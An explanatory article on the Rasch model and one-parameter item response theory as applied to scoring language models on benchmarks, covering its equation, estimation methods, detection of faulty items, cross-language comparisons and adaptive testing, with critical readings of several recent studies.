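# The Rasch model and one-parameter item response theory in AI benchmark measurement

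## The Rasch model and what follows from it

The Rasch model is a statistical model of test answers that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty. Both numbers are on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. The model is the simplest in item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict each answer from properties of the test-taker and the question. It is also called the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL, because it has one parameter per question. AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks on which they score language models. Each question or task is called an item, and each answer is scored as right (1) or wrong (0). These scores form a response matrix, with one row per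 language model and one column per item.

Most benchmark reports reduce a row of that matrix to the percentage of items answered correctly. This percentage depends on both the language model's ability and the difficulty of the items, so a score of 60% can come from a strong language model on hard items or a weak one on easy items. This isn't a problem when every language model answers the same items, but it becomes one when a benchmark drops or adds questions, when a lab runs only a sample of them to save money, or when somebody wants to compare two language models that never took the same test.

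Rasch came to his model through a version of this problem. In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 young adults who had struggled to read at school. Their schools had tested them repeatedly, but with harder texts as they improved, so error counts from different years could not be compared directly. In January 1952, as Rasch recalled in *On Specific Objectivity* (1977), about 500 schoolchildren each read two or three of the texts, and the number of errors on one text was roughly proportional to the number on the next. He described the expected errors as a product of two factors, one for the pupil and one for the text. His 1960 book, *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests*, also covered items with right and wrong answers, using data from a Danish army intelligence test. Andersen's obituary *Georg Rasch (1901-1980)*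 stresses that the model grew out of careful study of such data rather than out of theory. According to *Assessment of cognitive ability at conscription*, Rasch concluded that two of the army test's four parts, the matrix and number items, appeared to meet the model's requirements and that the verbal and spatial items did not.

### The equation and its scale

For a language model of ability θ and an item of difficulty b, the Rasch model states:

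P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When θ equals b the chance is one half. It climbs towards 1 as ability rises above difficulty and sinks towards 0 as ability falls below it. Solving the equation for the difference gives

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − b

The fraction P / (1 − P) is the odds of a correct answer, and its natural logarithm is the logit, the unit of the scale. One more logit of ability, or one less of difficulty, multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. In *An Individual-Centered Approach to Item Analysis with Two Categories of Answers*, Rasch wrote the odds as the subject's ability times the item's easiness. Taking logarithms turns this product into the difference that AI papers use.

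In a hypothetical example, four items have difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two language models have abilities θ = 1 and θ = 0.

| Difficulty b | Chance at θ = 1 | Chance at θ = 0 | Odds at θ = 1 | Odds at θ = 0 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 7.389 | 2.718 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 2.718 | 1.000 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 2.72 |
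| Expected score | 2.38 | 1.62 | | | |

On the full set, the stronger language model's expected score is 2.38 items correct and the weaker one's is 1.62. If the stronger model answers only the two hardest items and the weaker one only the two easiest, their expected scores are 38% and 62%, so their order reverses even though neither model's ability has changed.

The table also shows why percentage points are an awkward unit. The same one-logit advantage adds 15 points on the easiest and hardest items and 23 points on the two between them. The gain shrinks further near the top of the range, where moving from 0.88 to 0.95 takes as much extra ability as moving from 0.50 to 0.73.

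The zero of the logit scale is a convention. Only the difference θ − b enters the equation, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty does not change any of the probabilities. Land and Bikel (2026) make this point for IRT models generally in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Fitting the Rasch model therefore requires choosing a zero. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) centres the item difficulties at zero, while Rasch chose one item as a standard and expressed the others in terms of it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, compares the resulting scale to degrees Celsius, where only differences are meaningful, not ratios. A language model at θ = 2 is therefore not twice as able as one at θ = 1, and a negative ability only means an ability below the chosen zero. Abilities from two separate fits, each with its own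 zero, are not comparable until shared items or shared language models are used to link the two scales.

### Comparisons in which difficulty cancels

The last column of the table is the same in every row because item difficulty cancels when we divide one language model's odds by another's. Language model A's odds of answering an item correctly are exp(θ_A − b) and language model B's are exp(θ_B − b), so their ratio is exp(θ_A − θ_B). With abilities one logit apart, the ratio is e on each of the four items and would be e on any other item. Ability cancels in the same way when we compare two items, so any language model's odds on the item with difficulty −1 are e times its odds on the item with difficulty 0.

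Rasch called this property specific objectivity. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961), he required that a comparison between two individuals not depend on which items were used or who else took part, and he required the same of comparisons between items. In a later essay, he caricatured the alternative as a comparison between the volumes of a glass and a bottle that changes with the heights of some books on a shelf.

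Von Davier's handbook chapter *Rasch Model* shows that items can also be compared through a chain of other items. Suppose one group of language models has answered items 1 and 2, and another group has answered items 2 and 3. The first group's answers determine the difference in difficulty between items 1 and 2, and the second group's answers determine the difference between items 2 and 3. Adding the two gives the difference between items 1 and 3, even though no language model has answered both. Such chains justify putting language models that took different tests on one scale, but only if the Rasch model holds for all the items and language models in the chain. The Bradley–Terry model, which underlies pairwise leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, has the same form, with an opponent's strength in place of an item's difficulty.

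The cancellation applies to the true probability of a right answer, which a single response does not reveal. Rasch saw no direct way to check it in people, because they would come to recognise repeated questions, and he conceded that splitting the odds into an ability factor and an item factor was "rather bold, possibly even artificial". Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a language model, by contrast, can answer the same item many times independently if it has no memory between queries and is sampled with some randomness. The share of right answers then estimates P itself, and an evaluator can check whether the odds ratio between two language models stays constant from item to item. The error in these estimates shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats, so a serious check requires many queries.

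### Why the total score is enough

Another consequence concerns the plain count of right answers. Let x₁, …, x_k be one language model's answers to k items, each 0 or 1, and let S be their sum. If the answers are independent once ability is fixed, the probability of the whole pattern is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(x₁, …, x_k) = exp(θS) · exp(−Σ xᵢbᵢ) / Π (1 + exp(θ − bᵢ))

The ability θ meets the answers in one place only, the factor exp(θS). Every pattern with the same total shares this factor, and the denominator is the same for all patterns. Dividing by the probability of the total therefore cancels both:

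P(x₁, …, x_k given S) = exp(−Σ xᵢbᵢ) / (sum of the same expression over all patterns with total S)

Under the Rasch model, once the total score is known, the probability of any particular pattern of right and wrong answers does not depend on ability, θ. The pattern therefore adds no information about ability beyond the total, which makes the total score a sufficient statistic for θ.

If a language model gets exactly one of the four items right, the chance that it is the easiest item is 64%. For the other three, from easier to harder, the chances are 24%, 9% and 3%. These figures are the same for the language model at θ = 1 and the one at θ = 0, so knowing which item a model got right does not help to tell the two apart.

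Under the Rasch model, a language model that solves only the two easiest of the four items gets the same ability estimate as one that solves only the two hardest, which may look wrong to anyone who would give more credit for hard items. But if a language model scores 2 out of 4, there is a 59% chance that it solved the two easiest items and about a 1% chance that it solved the two hardest, whatever its ability. An unlikely pattern is a reason to doubt that the Rasch model fits or to look for a faulty item. Rasch noted that the pattern has other uses, even though it is useless for estimating ability.

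The converse also holds. If the chance of success is a rising function of θ − b and the total score is sufficient for ability, then the function must be logistic and the model is Rasch's. Consider two answer patterns that are identical except that one has item j right and item k wrong, and the other has the reverse. Their totals are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities cannot depend on θ. That ratio is the odds of success on j divided by the odds on k, so the log-odds on the two items differ by the same amount at every level of ability. This can hold for all difficulties only if the log-odds are a linear function of θ − b. A model with a normal curve instead of the logistic one would still subtract difficulty from ability, but the total score would no longer be sufficient.

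Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) conclude from this result, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, that AI researchers who use a mean score to summarize a language model's ability are in effect already assuming the Rasch model. The argument is sound where the score is meant to represent an ability. Researchers don't make this assumption if they report only the percentage of a particular benchmark that a language model gets right.

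### What the model adds to a table of accuracies

If all language models answer all items, the Rasch model puts their scores on a new scale but ranks them exactly as accuracy does. The usual ability estimate is the value of θ at which the expected score equals the observed total. On the four items, a total of 2 gives θ = 0.5. Because the expected score rises with θ, a higher total always gives a higher estimate, and equal totals give equal estimates.

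The Rasch model helps in other ways. When data are incomplete, it accounts for which items a test-taker answered. One right answer out of two is 50% on either half of the four-item test, but the ability estimate is −0.5 if the two items were the easy ones and 1.5 if they were the hard ones. An evaluator who knows the item difficulties can also skip questions that a language model is almost certain to pass or fail. Each ability estimate has a standard error, which is larger when the items are poorly matched to the test-taker, such as when they are all far too easy.

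Truong and colleagues derive two checks of fit from the Rasch model. No two items can correlate negatively across language models, and every item must correlate positively with the total score. They flagged the items that broke these rules in nine benchmarks and had experts read them. Up to 84% of the flagged items had real flaws, such as a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which about 5% are invalid, they report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterward. The checks are a weaker test of the Rasch model itself, because the proofs assume only that each language model has a single ability and that its chance of answering an item correctly rises with that ability. A benchmark could therefore pass and still have items that need a second parameter.

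### Four assumptions

The results above depend on how well the Rasch model describes the answers. The model makes four assumptions, each of which a benchmark can violate: all items measure the same ability, answers are independent once ability is fixed, all items separate strong from weak language models equally sharply, and guessing does not set a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer.

The Rasch model gives each language model a single ability, so a language model with a better chance than another on one item must have a better chance on every item. Von Davier's examples of tests that naturally suit the Rasch model are series of near-identical trials, such as high jumps over a rising bar. MMLU, a benchmark of some 14,000 questions in 57 subjects from chemistry to philosophy, looks rather different. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo,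 Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of failure from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B score 64.97% and 64.85% there, a gap of seven items out of 5,761, so the Rasch model would give them nearly equal abilities. Yet OpenBuddy does better on the order of adjectives, and Smaug does better on logical deductions about three objects. The pairs in the paper were selected as illustrations, so they do not show how common such reversals are.

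The extra dimension need not be a skill. Two variants of Mistral 7B have total scores four items apart on a 250-item task about humorous edits to names, but one is about 30 percentage points better on items where the right option is A, and the other is about 35 points better on items where it is C. In a separate experiment with 18 language models, Luo and colleagues found that items with the same right option grouped together more strongly when the evaluator scored option labels than when it scored the text of the options. So some of what looks like a second ability comes from the scoring procedure.

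The Rasch model assumes that nothing except ability links a language model's answers to different items. Answers can still be highly correlated across language models, simply because strong ones get most items right and weak ones get most wrong. Reading-comprehension benchmarks can violate the assumption because they ask many questions about the same passage, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses them as its example of dependent data. DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, asks each of its 250 questions in ten languages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed standard errors that allow for such clusters and found that they were 3.05 times the naive ones on DROP and 1.88 times on MGSM. DROP therefore gives about as much precision as a thousand unrelated questions would.

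These ratios probably overstate the damage to the Rasch model. If a passage is hard for every language model, its questions receive high difficulties and the assumption still holds. It fails when a particular model misreads a passage that others of its ability understand, and then misses all the questions on it. Isolating that effect requires correlating the residuals after fitting ability and difficulty. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) did this with an IRT model and found residual correlations close to zero on average. About 1% of item pairs exceeded the usual warning threshold on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, and 0.2% did on GSM8K, perhaps because of shared templates or topics. Neither benchmark builds its items around common passages, so the result does not show that the assumption holds for DROP. Near-duplicate items raise a related concern, because a test that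 contains them is effectively shorter than it looks. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark it examined, though similar wording is only indirect evidence of correlated answers.

Equal discrimination means that one more logit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every item. A wrong answer key violates this assumption because stronger language models then miss the item more often than weaker ones, so the item's curve slopes down. Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 language models to about 21,000 items from preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, according to verdicts that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong language models. One key favoured an answer saying that, in Japanese business etiquette, women are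 expected to take the lead in meetings. The Rasch model can represent such an item only as a hard one, and it gives the full point to any language model whose answer matches the wrong key.

The Rasch model assumes that there is no guessing floor, which is plainly false for multiple-choice items. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that random guessing among k options succeeds with probability 1/k, whereas the Rasch curve falls toward zero. For a language model at θ = −2, the Rasch model predicts a total score of 0.45 on the four items. If each item has four options and the language model guesses whenever it does not know the answer, its expected total is 1.34, and a Rasch fit that takes the difficulties as given would put its ability at about −0.4. Guessing therefore inflates the ability estimates of weak language models most and compresses the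 lower end of the scale. Items that require a free-form answer largely avoid this problem. Land and Bikel observe that a tempting wrong option can also pull success on a multiple-choice item below 1/k.

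## Estimating question difficulty and model ability

An evaluator has to infer every model's ability and every question's difficulty from a response matrix of ones and zeros. Evaluators usually do this with maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed answers most probable. It has three versions: joint, conditional and marginal. When the matrix covers only a few language models, the choice of version can change the estimated difference in ability between two models by a factor of two.

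### Joint estimation

The joint method treats all abilities and all difficulties as unknowns and estimates them together. Let xᵢⱼ be language model i's answer to item j, and Pᵢⱼ the Rasch probability that this answer is right. The logarithm of the likelihood is

ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ xᵢⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) − ln(1 + exp(θᵢ − bⱼ)) ]

The sum includes only the filled cells of the matrix, so missing answers are left out. The slope of ℓ with respect to θᵢ is Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ), the number of right answers minus the number the current estimates predict. The worked code in Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* starts every parameter at zero. It then raises the ability of each language model that gets more right answers than predicted, raises the difficulty of each item that fewer models solve than predicted, re-centres the scale and repeats. At the solution, the predicted number of right answers equals the observed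 number for every model and every item.

If every language model solves an item, no finite difficulty makes the expected number of correct answers equal the observed number, and the difficulty estimate goes to minus infinity. Evaluators usually remove such items before fitting the model. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because all the generative models in their panel gave the same answer.

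Joint estimation is fast, but it has a flaw that shows most clearly with two language models. Suppose A and B have answered several hundred items. They both solve some and both fail others, A alone solves 60, and B alone solves 20. Write δ for the ability gap θ_A − θ_B. If exactly one of them solves an item, the chance that it is A is

exp(θ_A − b) / [ exp(θ_A − b) + exp(θ_B − b) ] = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ))

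The difficulty b has cancelled. Items that both models solve or both fail give no information about the gap, because a total of two or zero right answers can come about in only one way. On each of the remaining 80 items only one model was right, and 75% of the time it was A. Setting the expression above equal to 0.75 gives the conditional estimate, δ = ln(60/20) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 logits, with a standard error of about 0.26.

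The joint method also has to give each of the 80 items a difficulty. The predicted column total must equal the observed total of one, so A's and B's chances on the item must add up to one, which puts the difficulty exactly halfway between the two abilities. A's chance on such an item is then 1 / (1 + exp(−δ/2)). The items that both solved or both failed have gone to infinite difficulties and drop out here too. For A's row to match, we need

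80 / (1 + exp(−δ/2)) = 60

so δ/2 = ln 3 and δ = 2.20, twice the conditional estimate.

The error comes from ignoring that these 80 items are informative only because exactly one of the two models solved each of them. If the true gap is 1.10, A has a 63% chance of solving an item whose difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities. But among the halfway items that exactly one model solves, A is the solver 75% of the time. The joint method treats this 75% as A's chance of solving any halfway item, which would require a gap of 2.20.

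Adding items doesn't fix this. With 6,000 wins against 2,000, the joint estimate is still 2.20, because each new item adds another unknown difficulty and only two answers from which to estimate it. Statisticians call such an estimator inconsistent. *JMLE is inconsistent!*, a help page for the Rasch-fitting program Winsteps, describes the reverse case from school testing, in which many pupils answer two items and a true difference of one logit between the items' difficulties is estimated as two.

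### Few test-takers, many items

The joint method inflates ability gaps less as the number of language models grows. With N models and many items, it stretches the gaps by a factor of roughly N / (N − 1), and a common correction multiplies the estimates by the inverse. Winsteps' *Estimation bias correction* notes that in practice the bias is usually smaller than the standard error. This is reassuring for a school test, where a pupil answers a few dozen items and the standard error is large.

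Benchmarks have far more items than test-takers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* lists matrices for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with 48 language models and 12,257 items, and for WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, with 14 systems and 812 items. The joint method would overstate gaps in ability by about 8% on WebArena and 2% on MMLU-Pro. Even 2% can exceed the standard error on MMLU-Pro, because it has so many items. A true gap of two logits would be estimated as about 0.04 logits too large, with a standard error of about 0.03 if each language model has around an 80% chance of answering a typical item correctly. The overstatement doesn't change the ranking, but it matters when somebody uses the gaps themselves, for example to predict success rates or to compare progress between two benchmarks with different numbers of test-takers.

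Difficulty estimates are also imprecise when there are few test-takers, whichever method the evaluator uses. If 50 language models of similar ability attempt an item and half of them solve it, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.28 logits. With 1,000 pupils, it would be about 0.06. The error is larger for very easy or very hard items.

### Conditional and marginal estimation

In school testing, conditional maximum likelihood usually estimates item difficulties. It uses the probability of each pupil's answer pattern given their total score, which does not depend on the pupil's ability, and finds the difficulties that make the observed patterns most probable. *CMLE* (2020), a note in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, explains that these estimates converge to the true difficulties as the number of pupils grows. Most software then holds the difficulties fixed and estimates the abilities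 in a second step.

That guarantee is of limited use for benchmarks, because an evaluator can write more items far more easily than find another thousand language models. The two-model calculation above instead conditions on how many language models solved each item. This removes the difficulties and leaves only the abilities, so the estimated ability gap converges as items are added. The note recommends conditional estimation for both test-takers and items. Conditional estimation takes more computation, because the likelihood for each item sums over all the ways the same number of language models could have solved it.

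Marginal maximum likelihood is another way to estimate difficulties without estimating each test-taker's ability. It averages over an assumed distribution of abilities in the population, as Briggs explains in *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*. A standard algorithm for this, expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps. It first uses the current difficulties and each test-taker's answers to calculate how probable each ability level is for that test-taker. It then uses these probabilities to adjust the difficulties until the expected number of right answers on each item matches the observed number.

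The assumed distribution of ability is usually normal, with mean zero and standard deviation one. Setting the mean only fixes the zero of the scale. Setting the standard deviation is a real assumption, because the Rasch model already fixes the scale's unit, and a poor choice distorts the difficulty estimates. It is also less clear what population a set of language models represents than it is for pupils in a national test. The pupils can be a random sample, but evaluators pick language models by hand, and many are variants of one another. Land and Bikel partly addressed this by choosing language models so that no two had answers correlated at 0.8 or above.

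### A calibration of 22 datasets

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tested how well the Rasch model describes real benchmark answers. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, uses 217,268 questions and 172 language models, drawn from 22 datasets in HELM, Stanford's public collection of language model evaluations. The datasets range from school mathematics and legal reasoning to toxicity detection and Thai exams, and between 32 and 135 language models answered each one. The researchers hid a random 20% of the answers, fitted the Rasch model to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones.

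The predictions for the hidden answers were scored by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The average AUC was 0.83 when each language model had a single ability across all 22 datasets, and 0.87 when it had a separate ability for each dataset.

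The AUC of 0.83 is weaker evidence than Truong and colleagues take it to be that one ability explains a language model's performance well across all the datasets. One of their baselines predicted each hidden answer from the question's average success rate alone, ignoring which language model was answering, and this already accounted for a large part of the predictive power. The AUC therefore mostly reflects how much easier some questions are than others. It could be high even if a single ability described the differences between language models rather poorly, and the gain from separate abilities suggests that the models' strengths do vary between datasets.

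The same problem affects another of their results. For 67 language models with known training compute, they replaced the free ability parameter with a linear function of the logarithm of that compute. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.82 on language models left out of the fit. Compute clearly predicts something about ability, but the model would achieve most of that AUC without it.

The paper's calibration formulas also have a problem, because they average over ability separately for each answer rather than for each language model's whole set of answers. Taken literally, this makes an item's difficulty depend only on its share of right answers, regardless of which models gave them. This does no harm when every model has answered every item, but it can bias the difficulty estimates when answers are missing systematically. For example, LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark that adds problems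 over time, and according to Stanford AIMS Lab, its older models attempted only the first 713 or 880 of its 1,055 problems. Only newer and generally stronger models answered the latest problems, so the formulas would make those problems look too easy.

Later versions of the study have different counts. A June 2025 Stanford post by Truong and colleagues gives 183 language models and over 78,000 questions, and their conference paper gives the exact number of questions, 78,712. The average AUC with a single ability is 0.83 in all three versions.

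### Predicting difficulty from the text of a question

Calibrating a new question normally requires running it on dozens of language models. To avoid this, Truong and colleagues predicted difficulty from the question's wording. They fed each question, preceded by a short description of its dataset, to the language model Llama-3-8B and took the resulting embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A linear formula then turned these numbers into a difficulty. They put this formula into the Rasch model in place of the separate difficulty parameters and chose its weights to make the language models' answers as probable as possible, rather than fitting it to difficulties estimated beforehand. They call this amortized calibration because the formula is learned once and can then predict the difficulty of new questions without further answers from language models.

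The researchers fitted one formula per dataset and one for all datasets together, then tested them on questions left out of the fit. The AUC was close to that of ordinary calibration across the datasets. Embeddings from a different language model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results.

Only the questions left out of the fitting show how well the method predicts difficulty. In 13 of the 22 datasets, there are fewer questions than the 4,096 numbers in an embedding, so a formula fitted to one of them could reproduce almost any set of difficulties for its training questions. A similar AUC also doesn't show that each question's estimated difficulty is right, since errors on single questions partly cancel in the average. The method looks good enough to give a new question a provisional difficulty, which an evaluator can correct once real answers come in.

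It is unclear why a question's wording should predict its difficulty. Truong and colleagues suggest that a question is hard when it differs from the text language models were trained on, but did not test this.

### Finding faulty questions

The response matrix can also reveal questions that do not belong in the benchmark. The Rasch model requires items to correlate positively, and in *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong and colleagues used this requirement to decide which questions experts should read first.

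For each item, they computed the average of its tetrachoric correlations with all the others. A tetrachoric correlation assumes that whether an answer is right or wrong depends on whether a continuous hidden quantity crosses a threshold, and estimates how strongly the hidden quantities for two items are related. The experts then read the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. In the benchmark with the highest rate of invalid items, they confirmed 42 of the 50 as invalid, which is the 84% mentioned earlier.

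Many of the faults were in the grading rather than the question. For a GSM8K item about the price of 20 popsicles and 4 ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, a scanning error had apparently turned the numeral seven into a three, so none of the options was correct. An item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, used "bird" as slang for a woman, and language models that took the word literally and wrote about birds got better marks.

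The 84% should be compared with the share of faulty questions a reviewer would find without flagging. The researchers checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30% invalid, nearly all because of the grader, which gives a rough baseline for that benchmark. Flagging therefore helps most where faults are rare. It also works better with more test-takers, and the researchers recommend 60 to 80 language models from at least ten organizations. AIR-Bench and the Thai exam had only about 40 models each.

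A more basic objection is that an item may have a low correlation because it tests a different skill, not because it is flawed. In a benchmark of mostly algebra items, for example, a few flawless geometry items could have low correlations. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this and show when correlations can become negative. Correlations stay positive, even with several skills, if the skills tend to rise together across language models and every item rewards them. They can turn negative if language models that are better at one skill tend to be worse at another, or if an item penalizes a skill. But the method ranks items by how suspicious they are, so an item with a low positive correlation can still be in the top 50. Evaluators who automatically deleted flagged items might make the benchmark fit the Rasch model better by narrowing what it tests. Land and Bikel's indicator is similarly ambiguous,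 since strong language models may miss an item because its answer key is wrong, because it has no single best answer or because it is too hard for them.

### The same questions in two languages

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, used the cancellation of difficulty to test whether language models know more about a culture when questioned in its own language. They gave 79 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages, some requiring local knowledge and others culturally neutral.

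They assumed that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged and gave each language model a separate ability for each language and type of question. Difficulty therefore cancels when a model's log-odds of answering the same question correctly are compared across the two languages, and the difference is θ_local − θ_English.

On the neutral questions, every language model did better in English than in each local language in the main comparison, by 0.79 logits on average. With that gap, a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English has about a 31% chance in the local language. Results on the cultural questions were mixed. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the neutral gap from the cultural gap to remove the effect of general proficiency in the language. For Telugu and Nepali, the local language trailed English by 1.22 logits on neutral questions but only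 0.27 on cultural ones, which gives the local language an advantage of 0.95 logits after the adjustment. The local language had an adjusted advantage in 98% of the model-language pairs.

The logit scale is useful for the subtraction. Accuracy on the same questions would also show which language does better, but gaps in percentage points are not comparable between question sets of different difficulty. The researchers used joint estimation, which has little bias here because even the cultural questions have up to 158 sets of answers each, one for each combination of language model and language.

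The assumption about translation is the weak point. The neutral questions come from a translated version of MMLU, which was written in English, while the cultural questions were written in the local languages and then translated into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers scores in the local language on the neutral set and in English on the cultural set. These effects add up, biasing the final difference in favour of the local language. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions, and the researchers kept only those with the top rating, which should reduce the problem. A set of neutral questions originally written in the local languages would show how much of the advantage remains.

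## Testing with fewer questions

After calibrating a benchmark, an evaluator can estimate a new language model's ability from a small part of it. The number of questions needed depends on how much each answer narrows the estimate, which the evaluator can calculate from the Rasch equation.

### The information in one answer

As in joint estimation, the log-likelihood of one answer x has a slope of x − p with respect to θ, where p is the chance of a right answer. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p), which measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. With the sign reversed, this is the item's Fisher information:

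I(θ) = p(1 − p)

An item's information peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, where difficulty equals ability. It falls off equally on both sides, so an item two logits too hard is as uninformative as one two logits too easy. If a language model has a 95% chance of solving an item, an evaluator learns little from seeing it succeed.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, set out the two facts that turn this into a standard error. Information adds up over independent answers, and the variance of an unbiased ability estimate cannot be lower than one divided by the total. On a reasonably long test the standard error comes close to that limit:

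SE = 1 / √( Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) )

A hundred items whose difficulty equals the language model's ability provide 25 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.20 logits. A hundred items whose difficulty is 3 logits below the model's ability provide only 4.5 units, which gives a standard error of 0.47. An evaluator would need about 553 of these easier items to match the precision of the first hundred.

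| Logits too easy | Chance of a right answer | Information per item | SE with 100 items | Items needed for SE of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.31 | 238 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.47 | 553 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.75 | 1,415 |

This is why a saturated benchmark, on which strong language models answer nearly everything correctly, measures those models poorly. The usual error bars are misleading here because they shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. On 100 items, the standard error is 5 percentage points at 50% accuracy and about 2.2 at 95%. But one more logit of ability raises a score of 50% by 23 points and a score of 95% by only 3. The same improvement is therefore 4.6 times the standard error on a test matched to the model's ability and 1.4 times on the easy one.

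### Choosing each question from the answers so far

Adaptive testing keeps the information high by matching the questions to the test-taker:

1. The evaluator calibrates a bank of items on earlier language models and then holds the difficulties fixed.
2. The program starts from a provisional ability, such as the average of the earlier models, and picks the unused item with the most information at that point. Under the Rasch model, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.
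3. The language model answers, and the program re-estimates its ability from all the answers so far.
4. The program goes back to picking an item, and stops when the budget runs out or the standard error falls below a target.

Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of ability until the language model has at least one right and one wrong answer, so many programs add a prior distribution for ability. For example, with a standard normal prior and a bank that has items at every difficulty, the program starts at θ = 0 with an item of difficulty 0. A right answer moves the estimate to 0.40, and a right answer to an item of difficulty 0.40 moves it to 0.74. If the language model then misses an item of difficulty 0.74, the estimate drops to 0.45. The standard error is still 0.76 after these three items, and lowering it to 0.316 takes 36 well-matched items in total. A language model of any strength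 will solve about half the items in such a test, so its percentage of right answers can't serve as its score.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran this procedure on 38 language models. They used 2,815 questions from a Chinese medical examination, which over 40,000 students had already answered, and stopped each test when the standard error reached 0.316. The tests took 37 questions on average. Language models in the middle of the scale needed as few as 23, because the bank also has a discrimination value for each question and the program favoured questions with high values. The strongest language model, OpenAI's o1, needed 73. Its ability was 2.25, but the hardest question in the bank had a difficulty of 1.44, so no question was well matched to it.

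Zheng and colleagues report that the short tests reproduced the full-bank ranking exactly. This is hard to believe, because the full-bank abilities differ by 0.04 or less in 19 of the 37 neighbouring pairs, and tests with a standard error of about 0.3 should get the order of such a pair wrong nearly half the time. The reported correlation of 0.988 between short and full estimates comes from the same numbers and warrants the same caution. Their simulation is better evidence about the value of adaptive choice, which needed 58 questions on average to reach the target precision, compared with 89 for random choice.

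### Simulated savings and real answers

Truong and colleagues report a larger reduction in questions in the March 2025 version of their calibration study. They simulated 200 test-takers with normally distributed abilities and gave some of them random questions and others adaptive tests, with up to 400 questions each. They aimed for a reliability of 95%, meaning measurement error makes up 5% of the variance in the estimated abilities. Adaptive tests reached this with 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and 86% fewer at best.

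The simulated answers came from the Rasch model, so the experiment could not test whether real language models' answers fit it. The saving follows largely from the formula for an item's information, p(1 − p). If item difficulties are normally distributed around a test-taker's ability with a standard deviation of one logit, a random item carries 0.207 units of information on average, and perfect matching saves 17% of the questions. With a standard deviation of two logits, it saves 39%. A saving of 53% therefore implies that many questions in these datasets are far too easy or far too hard for a typical test-taker.

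The largest savings also seem larger than the set-up allows. The paper reports that an adaptive test reached 95% reliability with 31 questions, but 31 Rasch items provide at most 7.75 units of information. For abilities with a standard deviation of one, that gives a reliability of about 89%, and reaching 95% takes at least 76 questions. The 86% saving has the same problem, because with a budget of 400 questions it means finishing in 56 or fewer.

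A small bank soon runs out of items near the right difficulty. In the simulation, it failed to reach the target with as many questions as a large bank needed. To enlarge a bank, Truong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write questions of a requested difficulty. On test requests, the questions missed the requested difficulty by 0.15 on average, but their difficulty was itself predicted from their wording. They also gave generated safety questions to real language models. For eight models held out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with those estimated from the original questions.

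Another experiment by Truong and colleagues used only real answers. They scored a language model on 50 random questions and then predicted its answers to 50 others. The Rasch predictions had an AUC of 0.78, while predictions from the average score had 0.50. An average score assigns the same chance of success to every question, so its AUC for any one test-taker is always 0.50. Truong and colleagues take this result as a sign that average scores do not generalize, but it would occur however accurate the average was. The 0.78 is no evidence for the ability estimate either, because the Rasch predictions for a single language model rank the questions by difficulty alone, and any other value of θ would have produced the same AUC.

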